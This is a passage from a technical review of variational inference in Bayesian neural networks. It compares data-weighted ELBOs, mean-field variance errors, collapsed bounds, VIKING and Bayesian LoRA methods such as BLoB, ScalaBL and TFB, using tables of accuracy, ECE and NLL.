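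The largest gain is in time. For ResNet-50 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the grid search took 144 runs of 37 minutes each, 88.5 hours in total. The new objective learned the prior variances during training, so it needed only four runs, one for each candidate learning rate, which took 2.2 hours in total. Each run took about as long as ordinary training, so nearly all of the saving comes from fewer runs.

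Harvey and colleagues also varied κ for ConvNeXt-Tiny on the three image datasets. Accuracy at κ = D/N was competitive with accuracy at the other values and far better than at κ = 1. When κ is much larger than D/N, the prior has almost no influence, and learning its variance has the same flaw as choosing weight decay by training loss.

### Comparison with separate variances

The apparent advantage of one variance over many in the table depends on the prior. When the prior is centred on zero, the Laplace method is more accurate than the data-emphasized objective in all eight ResNet-50 comparisons, with 96.9% for Laplace and 92.9% for the data-emphasized objective on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. When each method uses the prior that suits it better, they are nearly equal on 1,000 images, at 88.2% for Laplace and 88.5% for the data-emphasized objective.

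The two methods also differ in their objectives and in how they weight the data, so even a consistent gap between them would not isolate the effect of sharing one variance. The missing experiment would combine the data-emphasized objective with separate variances, a combination that Harvey and colleagues conjecture would work reasonably well.

The calibration results have a similar gap. ECE on CIFAR-10, again with priors centred on the pre-trained weights, was:

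| Network and number of images | Standard ELBO, one variance | Laplace, separate variances | κ = D/N, one variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1,000 | 0.261 | 0.324 | 0.055 |
| ResNet-50, 50,000 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 50,000 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

The new objective clearly repairs the damage the standard one does on small datasets. But it does not clearly improve on the probabilities from ordinary fine-tuning. With these priors, its NLL was worse than grid search's in 18 of 24 image comparisons and better in five, and the paper gives no ECE for grid search. The noise is useful mainly during training, where it helps set the prior. For accuracy, Harvey and colleagues predict with the means alone, since averaging over ten draws of the weights gave similar results.

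### How the data weight should grow with the network

Huix, Majewski and colleagues (2022) had already derived much the same scaling from theory in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average over M hidden units. With the standard objective, the KL divergence from q to the prior goes to zero as M grows. This holds for ReLU units too, because averaging makes the prior's predictions less variable as the network widens. To balance the two terms, the KL multiplier must be proportional to N/M, which makes the data weight λ proportional to M. For a fixed number of inputs, D is also proportional to M, so Harvey and colleagues' rule has the same form with a particular constant.

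With that scaling, *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network* (Descours, Huix and Guillin, 2023) proved that training by Bayes by Backprop approaches a well-defined limit as the width grows. These results establish how λ should grow, but the constant still has to be tuned.

In Bayesian inference, more data make the posterior narrower. But with κ = D/N, the data weight depends only on the size of the network, so the shared variance in the regression formula does not depend on N and is the same for 20 examples as for 20,000. It therefore does not behave like epistemic uncertainty, which enough data would remove. Huix and colleagues make the corresponding point about their own limit, where q does not concentrate as observations accumulate. They say q is therefore not related to the usual posterior, and its uncertainty needs careful interpretation.

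Zhang and Randrianarisoa assess the factor D/N directly in their wide linear networks. The average prediction is the least-squares fit, without the shrinkage that the prior should cause. The predictive variance is too large whenever N is at least (d + 1)², where d is the number of inputs.

By their formulas, with two uncorrelated inputs of unit scale and a noise variance of 1, the predictive variance at an input x is ‖x‖²/9 for any number of examples N, while the exact posterior gives ‖x‖²/(N + 2). The approximation is therefore too confident with three examples and correct with seven, and its variance is about 11 times too large with 100. So κ = D/N is a useful heuristic for fitting the means, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule and does not set the variance correctly in general.

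### Why learning the prior failed

Blundell and colleagues tried to learn the prior's parameters by gradient descent and found it "to not be useful, and yield worse results" (quoted by Harvey and colleagues). Harvey and colleagues' analysis suggests that this may be because optimizing an objective that rewards a q close to the prior also leads to hyperparameters that allow q to be close. But the analysis does not cover separate variances, which Blundell and colleagues used.

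In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) extend the argument to Bayesian linear regression with a separate variance for each weight. For a given q, the estimate of label noise that maximizes the ELBO is the mean squared error on the training set plus the average variance of q's predictions on that set. A mean-field q makes those predictions too variable, so the estimated noise rises. Higher noise gives the data less influence, which pulls the means towards zero and makes q wider still. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes prove that after each round of updates, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio is lower and the training error is higher than after the same round with a full covariance matrix. The two methods give the same results only if the exact posterior has no correlations between weights.

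Learning the prior variance as well makes the underfitting worse. Adding a few correlated directions to the separate variances reduces the underfitting, and a well-chosen temperature can then correct the rest. The bias also shrinks as the dataset grows. This bias is a plausible explanation of Blundell and colleagues' failure, but the proofs do not cover deep networks or the mixture prior they used.

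### Collapsed bounds

Learned priors did help mean-field networks in one case. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues (2021) gave every weight its own unknown prior mean and placed a zero-centred Gaussian prior of variance α on it. If the weight varies around its prior mean with variance γ, the best distribution over the prior mean has a closed form. Substituting it into the ELBO gives a "collapsed" bound that depends only on q, so there are no extra parameters to learn.

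The collapsed bound has nearly the same penalty as the standard one. The only change that affects training at fixed α and γ is that the penalty on each squared mean is multiplied by

f = γ/(γ + α)

Tomczak and colleagues suggest a default of f = 0.05. With γ = 1, a weight mean of 0.5 then adds 0.006 to the KL term instead of 0.125. The penalty on the variances stays the same, whereas a larger data weight weakens the penalties on both means and variances relative to the data.

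The table gives test NLL and error for a fully connected MNIST network with 400 units per layer and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In every row except the last, q has a separate learned variance for each weight.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 0.094, 2.4% | 0.68, 22.9% |
| Standard prior, KL term halved | 0.092, 2.4% | – |
| Learned prior variances | 0.068, 2.1% | 0.59, 20.2% |
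| Learned prior means | 0.047, 1.3% | 0.39, 13.3% |
| Both learned | 0.049, 1.5% | 0.41, 13.8% |
| Standard prior, fixed variances in q | 0.052, 1.7% | – |

Learning the prior means helped much more than learning the prior variances. On CIFAR-10, learning the means also beat dropout, which had an NLL of 0.49 and an error of 16.4%. Tomczak and colleagues also tried learning the means by ordinary gradient steps on the ELBO instead of with the collapsed bound, much as Blundell and colleagues had tried to learn their prior, but this changed almost nothing. For the small LeNet on CIFAR-10, NLL was 0.848 with a standard prior, 0.843 with gradient steps and 0.809 with the collapsed bound.

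The improvement seems to come from pruned units. Under the standard objective, some of the noise in their incoming weights reaches the output. In a small network for the Boston housing data, removing these units after training improved test NLL. With the weaker penalty on means, training instead moved their biases to about −2, which keeps the ReLU units off and blocks the noise.

Someone still has to choose the global factor f. Tomczak and colleagues report that their bound can guide the choice, and that it tracks test NLL as f varies. However, the plots that show this include a prior on f whose strength grows with the number of weights. If the means are small compared with √γ, this prior and the bound's own penalty on f together favour a value near 0.1 before the data have any influence.

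The last row of the table, which is the most relevant to separate variances, shows that fixing the variances under the standard prior nearly halved the NLL on MNIST and brought it close to that of the best learned prior. Learning a variance for every weight can therefore be worse than learning none when the prior is poorly chosen.

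## Linear regression: what independent weights do to predictions

Treating weights as independent distorts predictions even when the prior and likelihood are correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Bayesian linear regression. This model's posterior can be calculated exactly with a formula, so any difference between q and the posterior comes only from the independence assumption.

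Odgers and colleagues find that mean-field inference understates uncertainty about the weights but overstates it for predictions on inputs like the training data. The result for the weights fits the usual view that mean-field inference understates uncertainty. The KL divergence from q to the posterior heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so q shrinks to fit inside the posterior.

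### Two weights and one informative direction

The model predicts a label as θᵀx plus noise of variance σ², where θ holds the P weights. Every weight has a zero-mean Gaussian prior with precision α. If X has one training input per row, the posterior's precision matrix is

Λ = XᵀX/σ² + αI

and its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of Λ. Leaving out label noise, the exact predictive variance at an input x is xᵀΣx. The best mean-field q has the same mean as the posterior, and it gives weight i the variance

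s_i = 1/Λ_ii

This is the earlier optimal-variance formula, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. Since the means are equal, the two sets of predictions differ only in their variances.

Suppose there are two weights with prior precision 1, and every training input has x₁ = x₂. The data then say something about the sum of the weights and nothing about their difference. If they add a precision of 99 along the unit direction (1, 1)/√2, the variances are:

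| | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.505 | 0.0198 |
| Prediction at (1, 1)/√2 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| Prediction at (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 0.0198 |

In the exact posterior, the two weights have a correlation of −0.98, so their errors nearly cancel when the inputs are equal. Errors under the mean-field q are independent and do not cancel, so fitting q shrinks each weight's variance to about 4% of its true value. The prediction at (1, 1)/√2 still has twice the variance it should.

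### Why the average predictive variance rises

The main result, Theorem 3.7, is that predictive variance under the mean-field q is at least as large as under the exact posterior, on average over test inputs drawn from the training inputs.

The proof is short. For any covariance matrix A, the average of xᵀAx over the N training inputs is the trace of XᵀXA divided by N, and XᵀX equals σ²(Λ − αI). The trace of ΛΣ is P, because the two matrices are inverses. The trace of Λ times the mean-field covariance is also P, because each Λ_ii s_i equals 1. The two averages are therefore

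exact: (σ²/N) × (P − α × sum of the exact weight variances)

mean-field: (σ²/N) × (P − α × sum of the mean-field weight variances)

Each mean-field weight variance is at most the exact one, so the mean-field average for the predictions is at least as large as the exact average. The excess is ασ²/N times the total variance missing from the weights, so the same error understates variance in the weights and overstates it in the predictions. In the example, 99 inputs of length 1 with a noise variance of 1 would supply the precision of 99. The weight variances add up to 1.01 in the exact posterior and 0.04 in q. Dividing the difference of 0.97 by 99 gives 0.0098, the gap between 0.0198 and 0.01.

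The theorem assumes the same prior variance for every weight. It also concerns an average, so q can still be overconfident at individual training inputs. Odgers and colleagues prove that q never understates the variance along the direction in which the training inputs vary most. For test inputs equally likely to point in any direction, the average variance is too small, as is commonly claimed.

Odgers and colleagues also find that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the posterior's principal directions. In the example, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.0198. So if q is overconfident in many directions, it must be badly underconfident in a few. They have no intuitive explanation for this rule.

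### A thousand weights

The distortion gets worse as weights are added. If the prior precision stays at 1 and the data add the same 99 along (1, …, 1)/√P, each diagonal entry of the precision matrix grows by only 99/P, so every mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 99/P). With 1,024 weights, this is 0.912. The predictive variance under q in the informative direction is then also 0.912, close to the prior's value of 1, while the exact value is still 0.01.

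Cooling, which multiplies every variance by a temperature T, can correct the variance in this one direction, with T = 0.505 for two weights and T = 0.011 for 1,024. But q has the same variance in every direction, so cooling also lowers it to 0.01 in the orthogonal directions, where the data provide no information and the exact variance is 1. Predictions there then have a standard deviation a tenth of what it should be. Without cooling, the 1,024-weight q was nearly right in those directions, while the two-weight q would have needed T = 50.5 to match the exact variance.

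Simulations by Odgers and colleagues follow this pattern. For test inputs along the data direction, the best temperature was below 1 with two weights and much lower with 1,024. For orthogonal inputs, it was above 1 with two weights and about 1 with 1,024. Too little cooling also made predictions worse than too much did. In the 1,024-weight example with a label noise variance of 0.1, using the uncooled q instead of the exact posterior raises the expected NLL at an informative input by 0.66, while predicting with the mean weights alone raises it by only 0.002.

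Separate variances do not help here. Every weight has the same curvature, so the best separate variances all equal the best shared one. They would help if the informative direction involved fewer weights. The table gives the predictive variance in that direction when the same precision of 99 is spread evenly over different numbers of the 1,024 weights. The exact predictive variance is always 0.01.

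| Weights involved | Separate variances | One shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.912 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.912 |
| 1,024 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

Separate variances reproduce the exact posterior when the direction involves only one weight. Their advantage shrinks as the direction involves more weights, and it disappears when all the weights contribute equally.

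### A hidden assumption about input size

Proposition 5.1 in the paper makes the stronger claim that the mean-field predictive variance returns to the prior predictive variance as P grows. This requires an assumption that the proposition omits. Its inputs have the form ε(1, …, 1), where the variance of ε is fixed, so an input's squared length grows in proportion to P. The precision that the data supply along the unit vector in that direction also grows in proportion to P. The proof relies on this precision divided by P going to zero, but the ratio stays constant.

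If ten examples have ε² averaging 1, and the noise variance and prior precision are both 1, every mean-field precision is 11, however many weights there are. The variance therefore stays at 0.091 and never returns to 1. The proposition holds if the data's precision along the unit direction grows more slowly than P, for example if the inputs keep a fixed length, as in the calculation with 99. Mean-field overstates the variance even without this assumption. With ten examples and 1,024 weights, the exact variance along the unit direction is about 0.0001, so the mean-field value is 931 times too large.

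### Regression datasets and two IVON networks

Odgers and colleagues tested linear regression on several real datasets from the public UCI repository, with 500 bell-shaped functions of the inputs as predictors. They chose the noise level, the prior precision and the width of the functions by maximising the exact evidence. To create out-of-distribution data, they sorted each dataset by one feature and held out one end. For each of 15 splits, they searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact posterior's.

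On the training data and the in-distribution test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every measure of closeness. On out-of-distribution data, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. A user who tunes T on in-distribution data would therefore choose a value that makes q overconfident on out-of-distribution data. These experiments measure closeness to the exact posterior. A closer match does not guarantee more accurate predictions of real labels, because the model itself may be wrong.

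This cause of the cold posterior effect does not depend on data augmentation, curated labels or a bad prior, but it applies only where q leaves out correlations between weights, as in the mean-field methods that Cheng and colleagues tested.

The evidence for deep networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two depth-2 networks on points from a sine curve, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider uncertainty bands in regions with data. The theory predicts this, but it could also have a simpler explanation. IVON's variances depend on h₀, and if both networks started with the same noise per weight, the wider one may just have had a larger number of noisy weights feeding each output. The experiment also had no exact posterior to show which bands were right.

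### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Earlier work on networks had found the opposite error, too little variance away from the data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a mean-field Gaussian q. They considered two points on opposite sides of the origin, and proved that at any point on the line between them that is closer to the origin than both, the predictive variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two such clusters of data, it cannot exceed 0.02 in the gap between them.

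Independence is again the reason. For fixed incoming weights, the output's variance is the sum over hidden units of the outgoing weight's variance times the unit's squared activation, plus the variance of the output bias. Each squared ReLU activation is convex along any line, so the sum is too, and the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Correlations between outgoing weights could add negative terms that lower the variance at the clusters while leaving it high between them. Randomness in the incoming weights adds another term to the variance, which obeys a similar limit. The limit holds for every mean-field q, so changing the optimiser, prior or temperature cannot remove it.

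The exact posterior has no such limit. For a network with 50 hidden units and data in two clusters, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a markedly larger variance in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. Exact inference in an infinitely wide network did the same. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the standard train–test splits of the UCI datasets do not reveal the problem. Those splits are random, so few test points fall in a gap.

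A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance. In their construction, one of two units in the second layer computes the desired mean and passes it on through a nearly noiseless weight, while the other computes the desired standard deviation and passes it on through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

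Training did not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviation of trained networks with that of the infinitely wide network at 300 points along a line through both clusters. The mean-field networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and greater depth did not help. When training started from a q with high variance in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that variance, so the objective is at least partly responsible. Linear regression shows the same pattern of too much variance at the data and too little elsewhere.

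These errors matter when the variances guide decisions. In active learning, a model is used to choose which examples to label, here those with the highest predictive variance. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples from a dataset on ship engines and added 50 more. The table gives the root mean squared test error. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
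|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width, exact, chosen examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite width, exact, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, chosen examples | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random examples | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Exact variances cut the error by about two thirds. Choosing examples by mean-field variances was worse than choosing at random in networks with one to three hidden layers, and no better with four. The one-layer network repeatedly sampled the outer clusters and never sampled those nearest the centre of the data.

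### Width, depth and the mean

The mean-field q has the right mean in linear regression, but its mean can be wrong in a network, as Coker and colleagues proved for wide networks with odd activation functions. One reason is that the network multiplies weights together. If the output is w₂w₁x, the noise in w₁ adds μ₂²σ₁²x² to the output's variance, where μ₂ is the mean of w₂ and σ₁² is the variance of w₁. A large mean in one layer therefore amplifies the noise from the layer before it, and optimization can reduce this added variance by shrinking the mean.

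Coker and colleagues guarantee a return to the prior only when the width grows faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of examples and L the number of hidden layers. For 100 examples, that means widths well beyond 10,000 with one hidden layer and a million with two, ignoring constants. The predictions of deeper networks might therefore collapse to the prior only at greater widths, or the bound might just be looser for these networks. ReLU networks also fitted the data less well as they got wider, including on datasets where their predictions did not clearly approach the prior.

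Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that depth can compensate for independent weights. Multiplying the weight matrices of a network without activation functions gives a single matrix, and its entries can be correlated even if the original weights are not. With three or more layers, every pair of entries can be correlated.

In the two-weight example, suppose one hidden unit carries the mean prediction with almost no noise. Another computes x₁ − x₂, also with almost no noise, and passes it on through a weight with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The second unit adds a variance of 0.5(x₁ − x₂)², which is 0 at (1, 1)/√2 and 1 at (1, −1)/√2. This almost matches the exact posterior, although all the weights are independent. However, nearly noiseless weights add a lot to the KL term. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that solutions like this may have a very low ELBO, so training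 might not find them.

They also looked for evidence that deep networks have posteriors closer to mean-field. Using networks of about 1,000 weights on a small classification task, they drew samples around one peak of the posterior and fitted two Gaussians to them, with and without correlations. The cost of leaving out the correlations was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth, though the samples from some of the deeper networks were less reliable. For ImageNet, they collected published results:

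| Network and method | Covariance | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18, Noisy K-FAC | Correlated | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Correlated | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Correlated | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

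Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations between weights matter much less in large networks. That is reasonable for accuracy, but in the closest comparison, which uses SWAG, the version with correlations had about half the ECE. The ResNet-18 rows are weaker evidence about correlations because they compare two different training methods.

Foong and colleagues object that these tests do not compare the approximate predictions with exact ones. Farquhar's later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), describes a three-layer mean-field network with substantial uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. Depth can therefore help in practice, but no one has shown that it reliably helps, and Foong and colleagues' networks of similar depth did not benefit.

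### Keeping some of the correlations

A direct remedy is to let q represent some of the correlations between weights, usually with a few correlated directions plus a separate variance for most weights. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes prove that in linear regression this q still overstates the average predictive variance on the training inputs, unless the exact posterior has the same structure. A q with only the correlated directions, and almost no variance elsewhere, understates this variance. Training with this second q overfits when it also learns the noise and signal levels.

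In the ABᵀ networks of Toure and Stephens, two weights that share a row of A or B are correlated, even though the entries of A and B are independent. The layer also needs fewer variational parameters than a mean-field one.

In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) use just two variances and choose which directions in weight space each applies to. One covers directions in which small steps leave the loss of every training example unchanged, and the other covers the remaining directions. In the 1,024-weight example, a variance of 0.01 in the data direction and 1 in all the others reproduces the exact posterior, which 1,024 separate per-weight variances cannot do.

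In a deep network, the directions change as the weights move, and there are too many to store. At each training step, VIKING draws random noise for all the weights and finds the vector closest to that noise that is orthogonal to every example's gradient. This vector is the part of the noise that leaves the training losses unchanged. VIKING scales this part and the remainder by separate standard deviations and adds both to the mean weights. To avoid a pass through the whole dataset at each step, it works on one minibatch at a time and carries over part of the previous result, mixed with fresh noise.

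Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with ordinary training and IVON on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used a ResNet with about 272,000 weights for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million weights for Imagenette.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | 94.7% | 96.3% | 0.201 |
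| SVHN, IVON | 94.3% | 88.8% | 0.302 |
| SVHN, VIKING | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 82.4% | 86.9% | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10, IVON | 83.5% | 76.3% | 0.817 |
| CIFAR-10, VIKING | 87.7% | 89.3% | 0.407 |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 85.2% | 88.3% | 0.481 |
| Imagenette, IVON | 87.6% | 84.9% | 0.656 |
| Imagenette, VIKING | 88.7% | 90.6% | 0.403 |

VIKING had the best accuracy and NLL on all three datasets. IVON was underconfident on all three, which would be expected if a mean-field q overstates the variance on familiar inputs, but a poorly chosen h₀ could have the same effect. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON's variances on CIFAR-10 were nearly identical across weights, perhaps because they had hardly moved from their shared starting value. IVON's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also far below the 92.7% that Shen and colleagues reported for a ResNet-20.

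The table leaves out ECE because some of the paper's values are higher than the standard definition allows. For example, the ordinary MNIST network has an accuracy of 98.6% and a mean confidence of 99.6%, so its ECE can be at most 0.018, but the paper gives 0.247.

VIKING also did better than IVON at detecting most kinds of out-of-distribution data. When networks trained on clothing images had to pick out handwritten digits, the detection score was 0.898 for VIKING, 0.801 for IVON and 0.728 for ordinary training. A related method that adds correlated noise only after ordinary training scored 0.914. An average of five ordinary networks was more accurate than VIKING on CIFAR-10 (91.9%) but had a worse NLL (0.486).

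Even when they kept the correlations, Fadel and colleagues found that the KL term often dominated training, especially in larger networks, so they multiplied it by a fixed factor below 1 in every experiment. In their tests on a small network for clothing images, the factor was 0.0001, which corresponds to a data weight of 10,000N. Finding the directions also takes a lot of computation, because each projection takes ten iterations, each with its own backward pass through the network.

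## Fine-tuning language models: a variance per weight or one noise level

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A mean-field Gaussian over every weight of an 8-billion-weight language model would need 8 billion variances, for a dataset that may have only a few hundred examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem much smaller. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀, which has n rows and d columns, and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

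W = W₀ + BA

B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is small, often 8. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536 when r is 8. Bayesian versions of LoRA put a distribution over the correction, called the adapter, and treat the original weights as certain. They can therefore represent uncertainty about the fine-tuning but not about what the model learned before it.

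### Three ways to add noise to an adapter

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies Bayes by Backprop to A and gives B ordinary values. A sampled weight matrix is

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ ε)

where M and Ω hold a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of A, ε is standard normal noise, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of A are independent, but the weights in W are not, because one entry of A affects every weight attached to the same input. If r is 1 and B has the entries 1 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.1 in an entry of A moves two weights by amounts with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, always in the same direction.

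ScalaBL (2025) places r scale factors between the two matrices and learns a mean and a variance only for those:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, which keeps the weights of a trained adapter BA as the means. TFB uses a singular value decomposition to write B as U diag(d) Vᵀ, so the adapter is also the product of B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. Each entry in row k of A′ gets a standard deviation of σ_q/d_k. Multiplying by B′ scales this noise by d_k, so its standard deviation is σ_q in every direction that the adapter can reach. With singular values of 2 and 0.5 and σ_q = 0.01, the standard deviations in A′ are 0.005 and 0.02, and both become 0.01 in the full weight matrix.

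The decomposition removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the adapter unchanged, but a fixed amount of noise in A then has ten times the effect. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and rank 8, BLoB learns 32,768 variances and ScalaBL learns 8. TFB uses a single σ_q for the whole model.

TFB uses the largest σ_q that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. Shi and colleagues normally use 500 training examples and let the NLL change by up to 0.3% of its starting value. They run a binary search between 0.001 and 0.2 for at most five rounds. Each round tests the midpoint of the current range, then continues in the upper half if the change is within the tolerance and in the lower half if it isn't.

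### The tolerance as a data weight

Shi and colleagues prove that this search can give the same answer as variational inference over σ_q under two conditions. The NLL must be a convex function of σ_q between zero and some limit. The prior must be a Gaussian centred on the finished adapter's weights, with the same standard deviation in all directions, and that standard deviation must exceed the limit. Then, for any data weight λ, some tolerance gives the same σ_q as variational inference.

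The result covers only σ_q, because the means are fixed. Its prior is centred on weights that training has already chosen, so it is not a prior in the usual sense. The KL divergence must be taken only over the directions that the adapter can reach, because q has no spread in the others and its divergence from a full prior would be infinite. The theorem also does not give the tolerance that corresponds to standard inference, with λ = N.

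A rough calculation suggests that the 0.3% tolerance makes TFB's q far narrower than standard inference with one shared variance would. If the loss is quadratic and the prior is much wider than q, a rise of Δ in the average loss corresponds to a data weight of K/(2Δ), where K is the number of noisy entries. With 64 adapted layers of 4,096 inputs and rank 8, K is about 2.1 million. If the NLL starts at 0.3, the tolerance allows a rise of 0.0009, which corresponds to a data weight of about 1.2 billion. Standard inference would set the data weight to the number of training examples, which is at most about 10,000 in the experiments.

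### One noise level with BLoB's means

Shi and colleagues, who include the main developers of BLoB, compared the two methods on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC and OpenBookQA) and about which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence (Winogrande). They applied TFB to ordinary adapters and also to BLoB adapters, keeping BLoB's learned means but discarding its learned variances. Each cell gives ECE and NLL.

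| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Ordinary LoRA with TFB | BLoB, means only | BLoB means with TFB | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.164, 1.20 | 0.116, 0.85 | 0.124, 0.73 | 0.065, 0.53 | 0.054, 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.070, 0.46 | 0.051, 0.33 | 0.049, 0.29 | 0.024, 0.23 | 0.027, 0.23 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.138, 0.68 | 0.100, 0.53 | 0.094, 0.47 | 0.038, 0.40 | 0.043, 0.43 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098, 0.61 | 0.072, 0.46 | 0.064, 0.37 | 0.027, 0.33 | 0.029, 0.34 |

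The last two columns come close to the comparison missing from the IVON experiments. Both use BLoB's means, but one has a learned variance for every entry and the other uses one global number for all of them. The results are nearly equal, so BLoB's separate variances added very little at prediction time on these tasks.

The learned variances may still have helped during training. BLoB's means alone gave a better NLL than ordinary LoRA on every dataset, and an ordinary adapter with TFB added still did worse than BLoB. Training with noise evidently produced better means. Shi and colleagues did not train with one shared noise level, so it is unclear whether the noise had to differ between entries.

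The shape of the noise also made little difference. Shi and colleagues also tried BLoB's means with the same standard deviation for every entry of A, and with equal noise on every weight of the full matrix. The NLLs of the three versions differed by at most 0.05 on the in-distribution datasets. The singular value decomposition version had the best accuracy on the small Winogrande dataset, at 77.8%, compared with 76.4% and 75.6% for the other two.

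Adding noise to the last layer alone was enough for good calibration on a combination of six datasets. The model can then reuse the output of the earlier layers for every draw. With 100 draws, ECE fell from 0.047 to 0.009 and prediction took 924 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for ordinary prediction. Adding noise to all the adapted layers gave an ECE of 0.011 with ten draws and took 1,114 seconds.

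TFB's speed advantage depends on already having a trained adapter. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, TFB's search took as little as 908 seconds, while BLoB took 7,251 seconds, including training. Ordinary LoRA training took 6,489 seconds, which brings TFB's total to 7,397.

### Qwen3 and temperature scaling

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs on Qwen3 language models. The comparison is independent for BLoB and TFB but not for ScalaBL, which has the same lead author. Every adapter had rank 8 and trained for 5,000 steps with four examples each, and the methods that sample weights averaged ten draws. The settings came from the original implementations. TFB started from ordinary adapters.

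The comparison includes temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T fitted to validation data. If one of two answers has a logit 4 higher than the other, its probability is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

The next table gives ECE and NLL for the 8-billion-weight models. MathVerse has maths questions with diagrams, and the curve task is to identify which of four formulas produced a plotted curve.

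| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.079, 0.83 | 0.028, 0.28 | 0.030, 0.26 | 0.036, 0.26 | 0.065, 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.056, 0.35 | 0.033, 0.22 | 0.033, 0.22 | 0.026, 0.21 | 0.041, 0.27 |
| Winogrande, small | 0.227, 2.61 | 0.126, 0.58 | 0.108, 0.61 | 0.125, 0.65 | 0.199, 1.87 |
| MathVerse | 0.439, 4.76 | 0.097, 1.14 | 0.171, 1.22 | 0.153, 1.07 | 0.364, 3.18 |
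| Curves | 0.016, 0.09 | 0.014, 0.09 | 0.011, 0.10 | 0.026, 0.14 | 0.018, 0.09 |

Temperature scaling is about as good as BLoB and ScalaBL on the first three datasets and has the best ECE on MathVerse. One reason is that the model learns little from fine-tuning on some of these tasks. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was already 91.2% before fine-tuning, so training mainly changes the model's confidence, which a single temperature can correct.

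BLoB and ScalaBL were more accurate on MathVerse, at 56.9% and 58.4%, than ordinary LoRA at 51.3% and TFB at 50.3%, although the test has only 315 questions. On the curves, ScalaBL was the least accurate of the three designs, at 94.8%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary LoRA. ScalaBL, with eight variances per layer, was not consistently better or worse than BLoB, which has thousands per layer.

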